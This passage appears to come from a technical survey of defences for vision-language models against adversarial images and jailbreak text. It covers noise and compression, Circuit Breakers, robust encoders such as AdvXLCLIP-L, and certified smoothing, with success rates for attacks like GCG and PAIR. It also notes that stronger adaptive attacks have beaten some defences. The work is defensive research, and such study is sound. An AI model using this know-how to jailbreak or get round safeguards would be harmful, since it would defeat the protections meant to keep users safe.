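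However, Malik and colleagues say the protection doesn't extend to a fully adaptive attacker with white-box access. They recommend noise only where the attacker doesn't know what happens to the image after upload.

Adding noise to an image or compressing it doesn't affect typed text, so these defences can only weaken image attacks. Changing the text is a poor defence against image attacks. LLaVA with its ordinary encoder improved only marginally when Malik and colleagues warned it about altered pictures or put random strings before the question.

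### Circuit Breakers

A defence that acts on the model's output doesn't need to detect the attack. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) trains a model so that its internal processing breaks down when it starts to produce harmful text.

The training uses one set of harmful texts and another of ordinary ones. Let r₀ be the original model's internal state while it processes a text, and r the state of the model in training. The two losses are

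harmful text: max(0, cos(r, r₀))

ordinary text: ‖r − r₀‖₂

The first loss pushes the new state away from the one that led to harmful output. If r₀ is (3, 4), a new state of (4, 3) has a cosine of 0.96 with r₀ and needs more training, while (4, −3) has a cosine of zero and needs none. The second loss preserves the model's behaviour on ordinary text.

In the original tests, Circuit Breakers cut GCG's success from 88.7% to 11.2% on a Mistral model and from 44.5% to 2.5% on a Llama 3 model. On LLaVA-NeXT, a version trained on both text and multimodal examples cut compliance by 84% under an image attack with a budget of 32/255.

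Rando and colleagues trained Circuit Breakers on text alone and found that the defence also protected Chameleon against image attacks. Without it, the attacks below succeeded between 46% and 73% of the time.

| Attack on Chameleon with Circuit Breakers | New input for each request | One input, built on 10 requests | One input, built on 20 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image, one-hot shortcut | 0% | 3.8% | 1.3% |
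| Image, embedding shortcut | 3.8% | 6.3% | 10.0% |
| GCG | 10.0% | 5.0% | 1.3% |

With a new input for each request, GCG succeeded on eight of the 80 requests and the better image attack on three. With one input built on 20 requests, GCG succeeded on one and the better image on eight. These numbers are too small to show which input is easier to protect, especially as the images still benefited from the tokenizer shortcut. The defence also often made the model produce gibberish, which the researchers had to exclude from the successes.

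These attacks were only partly adaptive. Rando and colleagues optimised them on the defended model, so the gradients reflected the defence, but did not redesign the attacks to beat it.

Stronger attacks have since beaten Circuit Breakers on text models. The retuned embedding attack in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* succeeded every time against two of these models when it sampled several answers, and a little over 50% of the time when it didn't. Embeddings are an unrealistic input for a closed model, but Nasr and colleagues also reached 100% with ordinary text, written by a language model they trained to find attacks. None of these studies put equal effort into image attacks, so the success rates of 0% to 3.8% on Chameleon may greatly understate what image attacks could do.

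### Encoders trained to resist small changes

Adversarial training exposes a model to attacks while it learns. For a model with weights θ, an image x, a prompt p and a correct answer y, Malik and colleagues write the goal as

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ; x + δ, p, y) ]

In adversarial training, the inner step searches for the pixel change δ that does the most damage within the budget, and the outer step adjusts the weights to reduce that damage. Developers often train only the image encoder this way. One such encoder, FARE, produces vectors close to CLIP's original ones so that it can replace CLIP in a finished VLM.

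Malik and colleagues argue that keeping the encoder close to CLIP limits how robust it can become. They instead built LLaVA-1.5 around AdvXLCLIP-L, an encoder adversarially trained on a very large set of images and captions. In a second version, they also adversarially trained the connector and language model. The table shows averages over two captioning and four question-answering tests, with a pixel budget of 8/255. Caption scores measure agreement with human captions and can exceed 100.

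| Encoder | Captions, no attack | Captions, attacked | Questions, no attack | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6% | 0% |
| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, with adversarial training of the VLM | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |

The best model still lost about half its caption score under attack, but ordinary LLaVA lost nearly all of it. Starting with a robust encoder was essential. Adversarial training on LLaVA with ordinary CLIP lowered its caption score without an attack to 54.8, and its score under attack was zero.

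Making a model more robust lowers its accuracy on ordinary pictures, particularly those containing text. On a test of reading text in images, accuracy fell from 42.9% with CLIP to 31.0% with FARE and 39.0% with AdvXLCLIP-L. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) found that a robust version of CLIP did worse than the original on most tests of naturally occurring difficult images. R-Adapt, a method from *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026), reduces the loss of accuracy and also works on LLaVA.

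In the test closest to a hijack, the attack used 10,000 optimisation steps to try to force a chosen caption on each of 25 pictures. It almost always succeeded with CLIP. FARE gave some protection at 4/255 but little at 8/255, while the two AdvXLCLIP-L models suppressed the attack at both budgets. They also produced much less toxic text when given jailbreak images, although they had no training against jailbreaks.

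These results are more convincing than the noise and compression tests because the attacker had the defended model's gradients and no part of the defence was hidden. However, they apply mainly to small pixel changes. A jailbreaker can use any image, and a robust encoder doesn't stop the language model from following malicious instructions that are typed or written in an image.

Adversarial training has worked less well for text than for images. The Circuit Breakers paper tested a Mistral model trained against GCG. GCG's success rate fell from 88.7% to 7.8%, but the rate for PAIR, which rewrites requests in ordinary language, fell only from 69.5% to 59.9%. The model's score on a conversation test also dropped from 7.60 to 6.00. By contrast, Malik and colleagues' best model held up about equally well against other kinds of pixel attack. Images seem easier to protect than text when the pixel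 budget is small, because a small budget limits the changes a developer has to train against, while text attacks have no such limit.

### Does the model's design matter?

Some designs may resist image attacks without added defences. Fox and colleagues compared LLaVA-1.5, which places the image in front of the question as soft tokens, with Llama 3.2 Vision, which feeds the image into its language model through extra layers called cross-attention. They altered images to make the models answer questions wrongly, and measured accuracy on 500 examples.

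| Pixel budget | LLaVA-1.5-13B | Llama 3.2 Vision |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 87.4% | 42.8% |
| 2/255 | 80.4% | 36.2% |
| 8/255 | 79.0% | 33.0% |
| 16/255 | 76.8% | 36.2% |
| 128/255 | 67.4% | 37.4% |
| 255/255 | 51.4% | 31.4% |

LLaVA's largest drop was 36.0 percentage points, compared with 10.4 for Llama at a budget of 4/255. Fox and colleagues think Llama's cross-attention and much larger training set may have made it more robust.

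The evidence for this is weak. Llama answered 42.8% of questions correctly before the attack, although Meta reports 75.2% on the full benchmark, so the researchers probably didn't run it as Meta intended. It also had fewer correct answers to lose. At 8/255, Llama lost 23% of its correct answers, while LLaVA lost only 10%.

The attack also looks weak. Llama did better at 128/255 than at 8/255, which shouldn't happen with a well-optimised attack. Fox and colleagues used 5 to 30 steps. With 100 steps at 8/255, Malik and colleagues cut the score of a smaller LLaVA-1.5 from 75.5% to 26.3% on the same benchmark, and a stronger attack cut it to zero. An adaptive attack on Llama might lower its score much further.

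Even if Llama is more robust, the connector may not be the reason, because Llama's encoder, training data and language model also differ from LLaVA's. Chameleon gives clearer evidence that design matters, because its real tokenizer stopped many attack images that had worked with the shortcut.

### Guarantees for pixels and for text

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the model's decision, however much the attacker knows.

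For images, the main method is randomised smoothing. The software adds random noise to many copies of the image, runs the model on each and takes the majority decision. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the majority decision has probability p, no change to the image smaller than

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the majority decision. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and R limits the square root of the sum of all the squared pixel changes. A small change to the image barely shifts the cloud of noisy copies, so it can't change the vote much.

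Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, extend this to VLMs by having a second model label each answer harmful or harmless, so the vote is between two labels instead of countless sentences. If the second model mislabels answers at a rate e and the measured share of the majority label is at least q, the true share is at least (q − e)/(1 − 2e). The method usually needs 10,000 to 100,000 noisy copies per image, but they show that a hundredth or a thousandth of that can be enough.

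The guaranteed limits are small compared with real attacks. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, noise of standard deviation σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99 give a limit R of 0.58. Changing every value in a 224 by 224 image by 8/255 gives a total change of 12.2. To guarantee a limit that large with the same p, the noise would need a standard deviation of 5.2, more than five times the difference between black and white.

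For text, *RS-Del* deletes parts of the input at random instead of adding noise, and takes a vote among the shortened copies. Suppose it deletes each character with probability d. If an attacker makes r edits, all the edited characters disappear from a copy with probability dʳ, so the edits can lower the winning label's share μ by at most 1 − dʳ. With two labels and a simple majority, the decision is safe for every r up to

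log(1.5 − μ) / log d

With a deletion rate of d = 0.9 and μ = 0.99, this certificate guarantees that up to six edits won't change the decision. Extending the guarantee to a 100-character suffix would require deleting at least 99.3% of the characters, which leaves about one character of a 160-character prompt. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) still uses this certificate, and its smoothing baseline runs the model about 2,000 times per input.

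The text guarantee covers a classifier, such as a safety filter, while the image guarantee can cover a VLM's answer once another model has labelled it. Seferis and colleagues leave character and word edits to future work. They note that one could add noise to the text's embeddings, but a limit on embedding changes doesn't translate directly into a limit on what someone can type.

Separate guarantees for the image and the text also don't protect against an attacker who changes both. Suppose a filter blocks prompts that score above 0.5, and a prompt scores 0.9. If the worst permitted image change and the worst permitted text change would each lower the score to 0.6, the filter still blocks the prompt after either change, but both together might bring the score below 0.5.

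*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves a guarantee that covers a limited number of token changes and a limited image change at the same time. Its main test used a safety filter on pairs of text and images that are harmful only in combination. Such guarantees suit single components such as an encoder or a filter. Jain and colleagues note that it is still hard to certify a whole VLM, including how it combines its inputs and follows instructions, so current guarantees don't cover most attempts to control its behaviour.
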